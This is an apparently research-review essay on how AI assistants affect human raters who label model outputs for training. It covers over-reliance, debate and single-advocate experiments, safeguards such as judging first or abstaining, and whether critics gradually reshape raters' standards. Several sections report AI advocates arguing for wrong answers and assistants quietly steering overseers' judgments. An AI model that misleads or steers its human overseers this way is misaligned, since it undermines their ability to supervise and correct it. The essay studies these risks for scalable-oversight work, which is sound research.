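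Wu and colleagues would have preferred raters to use the lower-level summaries as an aid and return to the book when something was confusing. They didn't, partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and partly because it would have made the raters' task harder. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they should make fewer mistakes like the marriage proposal, but a person still needs 12 hours to read the book.

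Later work has mostly avoided replacing the source with a chain of summaries. In OpenAI's 2022 critique experiment, the texts were short enough for raters to read themselves. Jain and colleagues gave fact-checkers quotations instead of a summary. Shi and colleagues tested a divided task that was closer to the 2021 approach, but raters could still read both replies. Some researchers instead give the checking tools to an AI judge. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that such tools often, but not always, made AI judges agree more with known correct labels on factual, mathematical and coding responses.

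Digests can still be useful. Few raters will read a 90-page report for a single label, so without a digest they would often just skim it. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, selected quotations helped raters more than unselected search results did, so leaving material out can improve judgment. The danger is greatest when a model decides what to leave out and the rater has no practical way to look at the rest.

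### Does a shared frame just reduce noise?

A developer could reply that some steering is intended. Raters working alone apply different standards and notice different things, and their disagreements make it harder to train a reward model. If everyone sees the same critique or starts from the same suggested label, their labels should be more consistent.

Agreement among raters can rise without better group decisions. Suppose each rater, working alone, chooses the better response 70% of the time, and raters make their mistakes independently. An assistant then shows them all the same verdict, which is right on 80% of pairs. Raters follow it half the time and otherwise judge as before.

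| | Working alone | With the same assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 70% | 75% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 70.5% |
| The majority of five raters is right | 84% | 83% |

With the assistant's help, individual raters become more accurate and agree more often, but the majority becomes slightly less accurate because independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote, while mistakes from a common source do not. When the assistant is wrong, each rater has only a 35% chance of being right, so the majority is usually wrong too. As raters are added, the majority's accuracy would approach 100% without assistance but only 80% with it.

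Earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues found that people labelling without suggestions made more random errors, while those correcting suggestions made more systematic ones.

However, the example makes unassisted raters look more reliable than they are. Real raters share habits, such as preferring fluent writing, and adding raters with the same habit does not correct for it. If 70 out of 100 raters choose summary A because it reads well, a larger group will probably choose A too. A critique that points them all to page 71 could improve both agreement and accuracy. Each rater can check the page, so their agreement does not depend on trusting the assistant.

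The reply is therefore right about some of the agreement. Agreement that comes from better criteria should last when the assistant changes, while agreement that comes from one assistant should weaken. A developer could test this by showing two groups of raters the same pairs, with suggestions from a different assistant for each group, and comparing their labels on the pairs where the assistants disagree. If the suggestions have taught raters to judge better, the two groups should often agree. If raters mostly follow their own group's assistant, they will agree within the groups but not between them.

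This test needs assistants that really differ. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's, but only 0.44 against those of unassisted raters. The two models' labels were closer to each other than either set was to the raters'. Raters with different assistants could therefore agree because the assistants interpret a label the same way. A third group with written criteria and no AI suggestions would help show whether this is happening.

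Even a passing result would not settle questions of taste. If some raters prefer a readable summary and others a complete one, the developer can learn from their disagreement something about what people want. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* similarly notes that varied perspectives can be valuable when people label concepts such as hate speech, and that showing labelers the same suggestions tends to reduce that variety.

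A developer may decide that completeness should come first for a city council, and write that into the instructions. Raters will then agree more often because they share an instruction that anyone can read, dispute and change. A critic model that usually comments on style also gives raters a common standard, but the developer may never have chosen that standard and may not know it exists.

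## Which safeguards keep raters from simply deferring?

A safeguard against over-reliance helps when the assistant is wrong, but it can also make raters doubt good advice. If the assistant is right 75% of the time, each percentage point of accuracy lost on correct advice cancels three points gained on wrong advice, because raters see three times as much correct advice. At 90%, it cancels nine. As assistants improve, a safeguard is therefore less likely to raise average accuracy, even if it makes raters follow fewer mistakes. A developer might still want the safeguard, because an assistant's consistent mistakes can harm a reward model more than scattered ones.

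Almost all experiments on safeguards measure whether people find a known correct answer, not which of two responses they prefer.

### Arguments for both sides

An assistant that argues for both answers gives the rater no single verdict to follow. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 participants. Each question had two possible answers and was about medicine, contract law, evidence law or the invented language Lojban.

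Each participant received four questions, and the AI's own answer was right on exactly three of them. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Half of the participants could then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone questioned the AI in an open-ended chat before giving a final probability. Participants in the group with arguments were told that at least one argument had to contain a problem, and that finding a problem in one would not prove the other answer right.

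The arguments made participants move less towards the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. The average move was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. Someone who initially gave the AI's answer a 50% probability would end at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw the arguments were more accurate on questions the AI got wrong. But the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they were less confident in an AI that was usually right.

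The evidence about the AI's wrong answers comes from only 192 judgments, one per participant. Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the AI supported the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. In another 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Either would be harder with a model that was wrong but consistent.

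Two-sided arguments had a larger drawback in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. They would have led to higher average accuracy than a single explanation only if ChatGPT had been right less than 60% of the time. The one-turn debate at Google DeepMind did not improve accuracy either.

### Why some debate experiments show large gains

Other experiments with human judges have found large benefits from debate. The results depend partly on whether judges can read the source and on what the experimenters compare debate with.

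In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had professional writers argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, using quotations as support. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the whole story available. They were least accurate with the story alone. Seeing the quotations improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

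*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea that debate might work better if each side answered the other. Sixteen high-performing judges saw the added counter-arguments and had five minutes for each judgment, but their accuracy still did not improve.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions but hid the story from the judges. The debaters, mostly from a university debate team, could read the story and reveal short quotations that judges knew were genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned single advocates, each randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with AI debaters and advocates. Both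 studies measured how often human judges chose the right answer.

| Experiment | Could judges read the story? | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | Yes, for a limited time | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | 84% | 74% with one advocate |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | No | 78% | 80% with one advocate |
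| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | No | 88% | 78% with one advocate, 60% with no help |

Even a mediocre debate can tell judges a lot when they cannot see the story, because all their evidence comes from the debaters. Arguments add less when judges already have the story and useful quotations. A rater with two summaries of a 90-page report is somewhere in between, since the report is available but takes hours to read. Khan and colleagues also limit their findings to debates in which judges can trust the quotations. Otherwise, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

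Assigning the advocate at random makes deference look worse than it would be with an ordinary assistant. A judge who always defers to a randomly assigned advocate will be right half the time, whereas a rater who always defers to an assistant with 75% accuracy will be right 75% of the time.

This difference can account for much of debate's advantage. When human advocates in the experiment by Michael and colleagues argued for the wrong answer, judges still chose correctly about 60% of the time. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the advocate argued for the right answer. If advocates had been right on 75% of questions and judges had behaved in the same way, accuracy would have been:

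0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 60% = 81%

Debate's advantage would then be three points instead of ten, and would disappear if the advocate were right about 86% of the time. Random assignment is still a useful test of what could happen when an AI argues for false answers. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst-case version of RLHF.

The danger from a single advocate also depends on its skill. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 apparently defended false answers so badly that judges could often tell they were false. Khan and colleagues then selected arguments for persuasiveness and tested them on AI judges. These judges became less accurate when a single advocate was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were.

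Some of debate's benefit may come from seeing two sides, even if they never respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this with AI judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. On easy questions, the judges were right 73.5% of the time with one advocate, 82.2% with two advocates arguing separately and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so letting the advocates respond to each other seemed to matter more there. Human judges might respond differently.

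Some evidence also comes from disputed factual claims, where judges may already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after AI debates and did better than judges who heard from a single AI adviser. But Recchia and colleagues argue that a new method should have to beat an assistant that chooses which answer to support. In 2025, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any method had done so.

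### Questions for the rater to research

An assistant can suggest how to check an answer instead of arguing for it. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in the same four subjects. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read an AI's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and made a final estimate. Half of the participants also saw AI-written questions that they could research to check the answer.

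One item asked for the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The AI suggested looking up the exact meaning of each, which is a quick and decisive check. It also suggested, as a low priority, looking into nuances and idioms that might affect the translation. A beginner could spend a long time on that without learning which option was right.

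Participants were right 73% of the time with the checking questions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were on average no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. Participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's reasoning. In the insulation example, a rater could confirm that heating bills fell by a fifth and then trust summary A more, even though it omits the mild winter.

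The checking questions did not make participants less likely to move towards wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, the questions only made participants move less towards right answers. This is the opposite of what a safeguard should do, because it increases under-reliance without reducing over-reliance.

Better questions might have worked, since experts judged only about 40% of the AI's questions likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. The questions may also have distracted participants from their own ideas. In the first of two waves, participants with the questions did significantly worse than those without, but the difference disappeared after the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer.

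Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the questions with web searches but no AI help. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more than those of the assisted participants. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, the results raise the possibility that assistance moves both the best and the worst raters closer to the AI's level.

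### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult exam questions while chatting with an AI assistant. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for either people or the assistant alone. On questions about a long story, with a five-minute limit, people were right 77% of the time with the assistant and 49% without it, while the assistant alone was right 59% of the time. Better prompting raised the assistant's own accuracy to about 66% on each task, still well below the combined results.

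This could mean that people were good at spotting the assistant's mistakes. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam conversations, they found that people who sent more than one message were less likely to be right. Correct answers followed an average of 4.5 messages and wrong answers 5.6. The gap was larger in a second dataset. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

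A rough calculation shows that this strategy could produce the whole improvement. Each exam question had four options. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, an accuracy of 57% means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they then accepted the assistant's answer to all the other questions, their accuracy would be:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.76

This is almost exactly the 75% Bowman and colleagues observed. The calculation assumes the assistant was equally accurate whether or not people knew the answer. It was probably less accurate on questions people found hard, so the close match may be partly luck. People may also have sent more messages when a question was difficult, in which case the longer chats did not cause the mistakes.

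For the story questions, the same calculation predicts 72% accuracy, five points less than people achieved. They may have gained those five points by asking the assistant for quotations and searching the story for them. The reanalysis found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions.

Both results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one unusually strong participant from each. Unlike most raters, participants learned the correct answer after every question. The strategy will help less with factual questions as assistants learn more of what people know. It might still help with preference labels, since an assistant can only estimate a rater's own reaction to a response.

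### Judging first, then seeing the help

Raters who choose a response before they see any assistance cannot start from the assistant's verdict. Some participants in the exam experiment used a similar strategy without being told to, asking the assistant for facts and definitions before asking for the answer. One said this helped them avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before following an AI. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding thinking. Participants were making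 decisions that had correct answers rather than labelling preferences.

Raters who judge first can still defer to the AI. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, every participant gave a probability before seeing any help, then moved a long way towards the AI's answers. No group saw the help first, so we can't tell whether judging first reduced this movement. In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right only 55% of the time, so they had little reason to insist on them. A rater who has read two summaries carefully may have better reasons to disagree with an assistant.

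Even if asking raters for a label before they see the AI's help doesn't affect their final label, it lets the developer see which labels changed. However, raters must judge every pair twice, and they may rush the first judgment if they know that help is coming.

Some recent review tools include a version of this safeguard. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a tool that hides the AI's evaluation of a document until the reviewer has finished their own, then shows both side by side, with the evidence behind the AI's. The paper demonstrates the tool with a simulated review of one research paper but does not test how it affects reviewers' judgments.

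*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker safeguard. Its tool for evaluating chatbot answers shows reviewers an AI's suggested label from the start, but reviewers have to select a label themselves instead of just approving or rejecting the suggestion. This prevents them from approving it with a single careless click, though the suggestion can still anchor their choice.

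Eight people tried the tool in a pilot and reviewed about 40 answers. Five of the six who completed a questionnaire said it made evaluation more efficient. The pilot had no comparison group, so it does not show whether selecting a label reduces over-reliance. The human labels also determine which AI judges the tool relies on, so reviewers who defer too often would bias it toward judges that agree with the suggestions.

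### Making it cheaper to check

Deferring can be sensible if checking takes a lot of work and rarely changes the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. How much they over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to check, and how much money they could earn.

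The value of checking to a rater can be surprisingly low. If a rater would otherwise accept the assistant's answer, checking increases their expected bonus by:

(1 − q) × d × b

Checking the assistant's answer raises a rater's expected bonus by (1 − q)db, where q is the assistant's accuracy, d is the chance that checking corrects a mistake, and b is the bonus for a right answer. In the second wave of the research experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the bonus was $15 and the assistant was right 75% of the time, so even perfect checking would have earned a participant only $3.75 more per question on average, for about 20 minutes of work. If checking corrected half of the mistakes, it would have earned less than $2.

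This may help explain why the bonus made so little difference. Among participants without the checking questions, accuracy was 74% in both waves. Doubling the pay of accurate raters did not prevent over-reliance in the Google DeepMind experiment either. Bonuses are also hard to use for preference labels because there is often no correct answer to reward. Making checking easier may be more practical for developers.

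Quotations from the source text are one way to keep raters from simply deferring. In the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges could click a quotation to jump to the relevant part of the story, which was then highlighted. Judges with quotations were more accurate than those with only the story, and took a median of 54 seconds rather than 69. This agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that evidence without a verdict helped raters most.

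Genuine quotations can still mislead if the assistant leaves out the important ones. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of judges' mistakes with a single human advocate, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest advocate. In a debate, the other side can quote what the first left out, but it may fail to do so. In 46% of judges' mistakes after human debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had not used the evidence well.

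### Letting raters say they are unsure

A developer can also let raters abstain when they are unsure, or discard the judgments they mark as unsure. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, judges who saw a finished debate were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions. They were right on 94% of these, compared with 88% of all questions.

Parrish and colleagues changed the pay in their debate experiment so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%. After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, judges gave wrong answers 13.3% of the time, down from 20.7%. But right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%, so judges gave up about one right answer for each wrong one they avoided. Discarding answers at random would have been much worse, removing more than three right answers for each wrong one.

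Abstaining helps only if raters are less confident when they are wrong. Assistance can weaken that connection, as when the freelancers became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. In the exam experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the group's combined answers were right only 81% of the time when the group was 99% confident.

Discarding uncertain preference judgments would mostly remove close comparisons, where unassisted raters did better than the AI in the study by Shi and colleagues. A developer could therefore lose some of the most useful human labels.

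### Matching safeguards to errors

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Main cost | Did these studies test it on preference choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both sides | Over-reliance on a single verdict | More reading, and possibly less benefit from correct advice | Yes, in a similar form (Shi and colleagues) |
| AI-written checking questions | Over-reliance on claims the rater has not checked | Research time, and more doubt about correct answers | Only a version in which the AI had answered many of the questions (Shi and colleagues) |
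| Judging first | Anchoring on the assistant's verdict | A second judgment for every pair | No |
| Quotations that are easy to check | Over-reliance on false claims, and under-reliance on correct ones | Risk of overlooking what the assistant left out | No |
| Option to abstain | Wrong labels from unsure raters | Fewer labels, especially on close comparisons | No |

Neither test by Shi and colleagues was a controlled comparison, and the reasons they showed for each reply still seemed to reveal which one the model favoured. On questions of taste, showing raters an argument for each side may therefore still steer them towards the model's favoured reply.

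## Does repeated assistance train raters to judge as the assistant does?

An assistant informs a rater when it points out a fact about the case that the rater can check and that changes the rater's judgment. It trains a rater when the rater later applies the assistant's standards to new cases without help. Suppose a critique says that summary A of the insulation report omits the warning on page 71, and the rater checks the page and switches to summary B. The critique has informed the rater. If the same rater compares two summaries of a report on bus lanes a month later, without an assistant, and looks for a missing caveat, the critique has probably trained the rater too.

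Repeated assistance can make raters better or worse at judging on their own. A rater who learns the skill of looking for buried caveats will give better labels, even on reports the assistant never reviewed. But a rater who has read hundreds of comments about stiff sentences may learn a bias against plain prose and start to mark it down regardless of the instructions. Raters can also learn to stop searching for problems because the assistant usually does it for them, and then find fewer without the assistant than they did before they had it.

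### An experiment that would separate the two

A single assisted label can't show whether the assistant informed the rater, trained them or did both. To find out, an experimenter has to take the assistant away:

1. Raters label pairs of responses without help. Some pairs contain a planted flaw. In others, both responses are accurate, but one is more complete and the other is easier to read.
2. For several weeks, the raters work in three randomly assigned groups. One group's assistant mostly comments on completeness, another's mostly comments on readability, and a control group works alone. All the critiques are accurate, and both responses in a pair get the same number.
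3. All the raters label new pairs on new subjects without help.
4. They do this again a month or two later, with no assistance in between.

The control group is necessary because practice alone changes people, as it did for the unassisted fact-checkers at Google DeepMind. Suppose each group starts by choosing the more complete response in 50% of the trade-off pairs, and afterwards the completeness group chooses it in 62%, the readability group in 43% and the control group in 52%. Compared with the control group, each assisted group moved nine or ten points towards its own assistant's judgements. Nobody saw a critique of the new pairs, so the gap can't be explained by facts that critiques revealed about them.

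| Result on new pairs, without help | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The assisted groups judge like the control group | The assistants only informed the raters, or the weeks of assistance were too few |
| The assisted groups find more planted flaws than the control group | The raters learned a skill |
| The assisted groups find fewer planted flaws | The raters lost a skill or stopped searching |
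| The groups move apart on trade-offs, each towards its own assistant | The raters took over the assistant's standard |
| The groups differ at first but not at the delayed retest | The effect was temporary |

Whether a learned standard is a bias depends on the developer's instructions. If they put completeness first, the completeness group has learned to follow them, while the readability group has learned to ignore them. If they leave the choice open, the developer has no grounds for calling either group wrong.

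The nearest evidence comes from other tasks, and most of it concerns judgments with a correct answer.

### People can take over an AI's errors

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their responses answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

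Another 50 people then worked with this classifier for 300 rounds. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the two differed, but their first answers changed as well. Before they saw the classifier's answers, 49.9% of their own were "more sad". While they worked with it, an average of 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", and 61.4% were in the last block of rounds. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no clear drift.

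One common safeguard is to have raters judge before they see any help. This protects a label from the assistant's comments on that pair, but not from what the rater has picked up on earlier pairs. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged first every time, and their judgments still drifted toward the AI's.

An accurate AI instead made people's own judgments more accurate. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right before seeing an algorithm's answer. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With an algorithm that answered about 25 points too high, their own estimates rose by about two points, and by about five in a follow-up with more rounds. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same. Developers therefore can't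 rely on asking raters to find out whether an assistant is making their judgment worse.

In both tasks, people kept seeing the AI's answers between their own, so the results don't show how long the drift would last. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, later took the AI away. Participants first learned and practised a simple rule for diagnosing images of imaginary tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was diseased. A fictitious AI then suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the ten that had 40% dark and 60% light cells.

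In the first experiment, people assisted by the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for people working alone. In the second, 199 people classified another 25 samples after the AI's suggestions stopped, and those who had worked with the AI repeated its type of error. Knowing the correct rule did not fully prevent these errors, so written instructions may not stop raters from learning a conflicting standard from an assistant.

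A later experiment with the same two phases, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that such a warning reduced this carry-over. But a similar warning did not stop raters at Google DeepMind from following wrong verdicts while the assistant was present.

These tasks differ greatly from preference labelling. Each judgment takes seconds and has a correct answer, and the AI gives a verdict without reasons. A rater who reads two long responses has much more information to judge from, which could weaken the effect. But a rater without a correct answer to check against may also have less reason to resist the assistant's standard.

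### Opinions can move too

Evidence on opinions comes from research on writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

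In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose views the assistant probably contradicted, only 30% thought its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

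Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so most of them were not just copying. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have written. If so, a rating form that lets raters copy a critique into their own list with one click, like the one Saunders and colleagues used, may train them more than a form that shows the same critique beside an empty box, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

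Participants took the survey in the same session as the writing, and the researchers didn't measure their opinions beforehand or again later. A follow-up with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, also found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, so the effect isn't limited to a topic on which few people have firm views.

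Neither study asked people to judge a new question by the assistant's standard. A person can come to think better of social media without changing how they weigh arguments about other topics. Even if such changes fade, raters who use an assistant every day would keep being influenced, so fading would protect their labels only after the assistance stopped.

### Skills gained and lost

An assistant that is always right can still teach people nothing. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The study used only items that the chatbot had judged correctly in testing.

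Accuracy rose by about 21 points when participants discussed an item with the chatbot. But their unassisted accuracy on new items right after the discussion was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this drop was on fake items.

Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, is a better measure of lost skill than accuracy after the discussions. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95% range from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so it may not have changed at all. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the steeper fall after the discussions. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how accuracy would have changed over four weeks without the chatbot.

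The same range allows for only a small learned skill, but participants had discussed only eight items before the last session began, and raters may read that many critiques in a morning.

An exploratory analysis suggests that the way an assistant helps people affects what they learn. Participants judged fake items more accurately before using the chatbot if it tended to ask them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46), and less accurately if it tended to give away the answer at the start (−0.31). During the discussions, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy. This is only tentative evidence, because the researchers tested 21 such habits and people who were already good at spotting fakes may simply have had different conversations. Still, a developer may have to choose between making current labels more accurate and improving raters' own judgment.

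Medicine offers longer-term evidence, from doctors who use software that detects possible polyps during colonoscopies. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it came into routine use with those done without it in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The study was not randomised, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the fall.

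A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After |
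|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept about half of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Once the researchers accounted for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same as at the start. The trial showed no sign that the doctors had learned from the software or lost skill because of it.

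The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times their earlier level (range 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level (range 0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss would fit both results. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

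Beginners may learn more from assistance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reports that trainees who learned with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. But the study used past records of only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could account for the difference.

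These medical studies all concern something close to flaw-finding. They are mainly useful for preference labelling as a guide to measurement, because each depended on records of people working without help. A developer who gives raters an assistant on every pair will have no such records. The developer could notice if raters began to miss more flaws by withholding the assistant on a small random share of pairs.

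### Shaping preferences on purpose

Some researchers have tried to train raters' preferences deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people chose between two short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

People could choose between the paths by at least two rules. One is partial return, the points the vehicle collects along the path. The other is regret, the points it gives up compared with the best possible driving. Suppose the destination is seven moves away, so the best total is 50 − 7 = 43. Path A spends five moves collecting three coins and ends ten moves from the destination. Path B spends five moves driving straight towards the destination.

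| | Partial return | Best possible total after this path | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −5 + 3 = −2 | −2 + 50 − 10 = 38 | 43 − 38 = 5 |
| Path B | −5 | −5 + 50 − 2 = 43 | 43 − 43 = 0 |

Path A is better by partial return, but path B is better by regret. An algorithm that infers people's goals from their choices has to assume they follow one of these rules, and it may learn the wrong goals if they follow the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to get people to choose by the rule the algorithm assumed.

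In one experiment with 124 people, some participants saw each path's partial return or regret. Nobody was told to use the number, but choices moved towards whichever rule it reflected. In another experiment, with ten people per group, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then made 50 choices each. Their choices also followed the taught rule more closely than a control group's did. Changing only the question on the form had an effect in some settings but not in others.

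In the most relevant test, participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. Those who had learned partial return still followed it more than the control group did in the new game, but those who had learned regret did not follow regret more than the control group did. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate in an unfamiliar game, and participants who had learned it did report more trouble staying focused.

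If critiques train people in a similar way, raters may pick up an assistant's simplest standards most easily. After reading the critique "It has no headings," anyone can check the next response for headings, but checking whether it leaves out evidence that weakens its main conclusion requires reading the source each time. An assistant that made both kinds of comment equally often could then leave raters with a stronger habit of checking for headings than for missing evidence.

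Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not what people want. They can make that distinction because they taught everyone the goals of the game, including the value of a coin. Summaries of a report have no set point values, so if a rater chooses the more readable one after a month of critiques about readability, the developer can't tell whether the rater's taste has changed or only the rule the rater uses when filling in the form. The experiments also used lessons and displayed numbers, not AI-written critiques. They show that people can learn a standard for expressing preferences, but not that ordinary assistance teaches one.

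### When the critic learns from the raters it assists

The raters in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues had helped train the critic model that later assisted them. They wrote summaries, then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and then marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers retrained the model on all of this material after each round of collection. During the experiment, each critique appeared with the model's score for how helpful it was, which was in effect a prediction of what raters from the same pool would approve of.

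Saunders and colleagues describe this as using their models to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful at the base task". The argument for this is that no rater notices everything. If ten kinds of flaw matter and each rater usually looks for four, a critic model trained on everyone's critiques can point out all ten, so each rater also sees the flaws that colleagues would have noticed.

Ordinary rater training has much the same purpose. A supervisor goes through examples with new raters and explains which errors they missed until they apply the instructions in the same way. This is calibration when it concerns factual errors or priorities the developer has written down, and a critic model could provide it on every pair instead of in an occasional session. Raters who learned to check for missing caveats themselves would also depend less on the critic.

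The experiment doesn't show that repeated assistance trained raters to judge as the assistant does. Raters found more flaws when they could see the critiques, which is evidence that the critiques informed them. Testing whether the same raters also became more careful would have required giving them new summaries without critiques. A critic that has learned mainly from one pool of raters will also probably miss much of what the whole pool misses, which limits how much it can improve their judgment.

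An assistant trained on the pool's labels could also exaggerate a habit that the raters share. When Glickman and Sharot trained their classifier on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its answers leaned toward "more sad" by the same three percentage points. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in an image helps to predict the label, the best guess is always the more common answer, even if it is only slightly more common.

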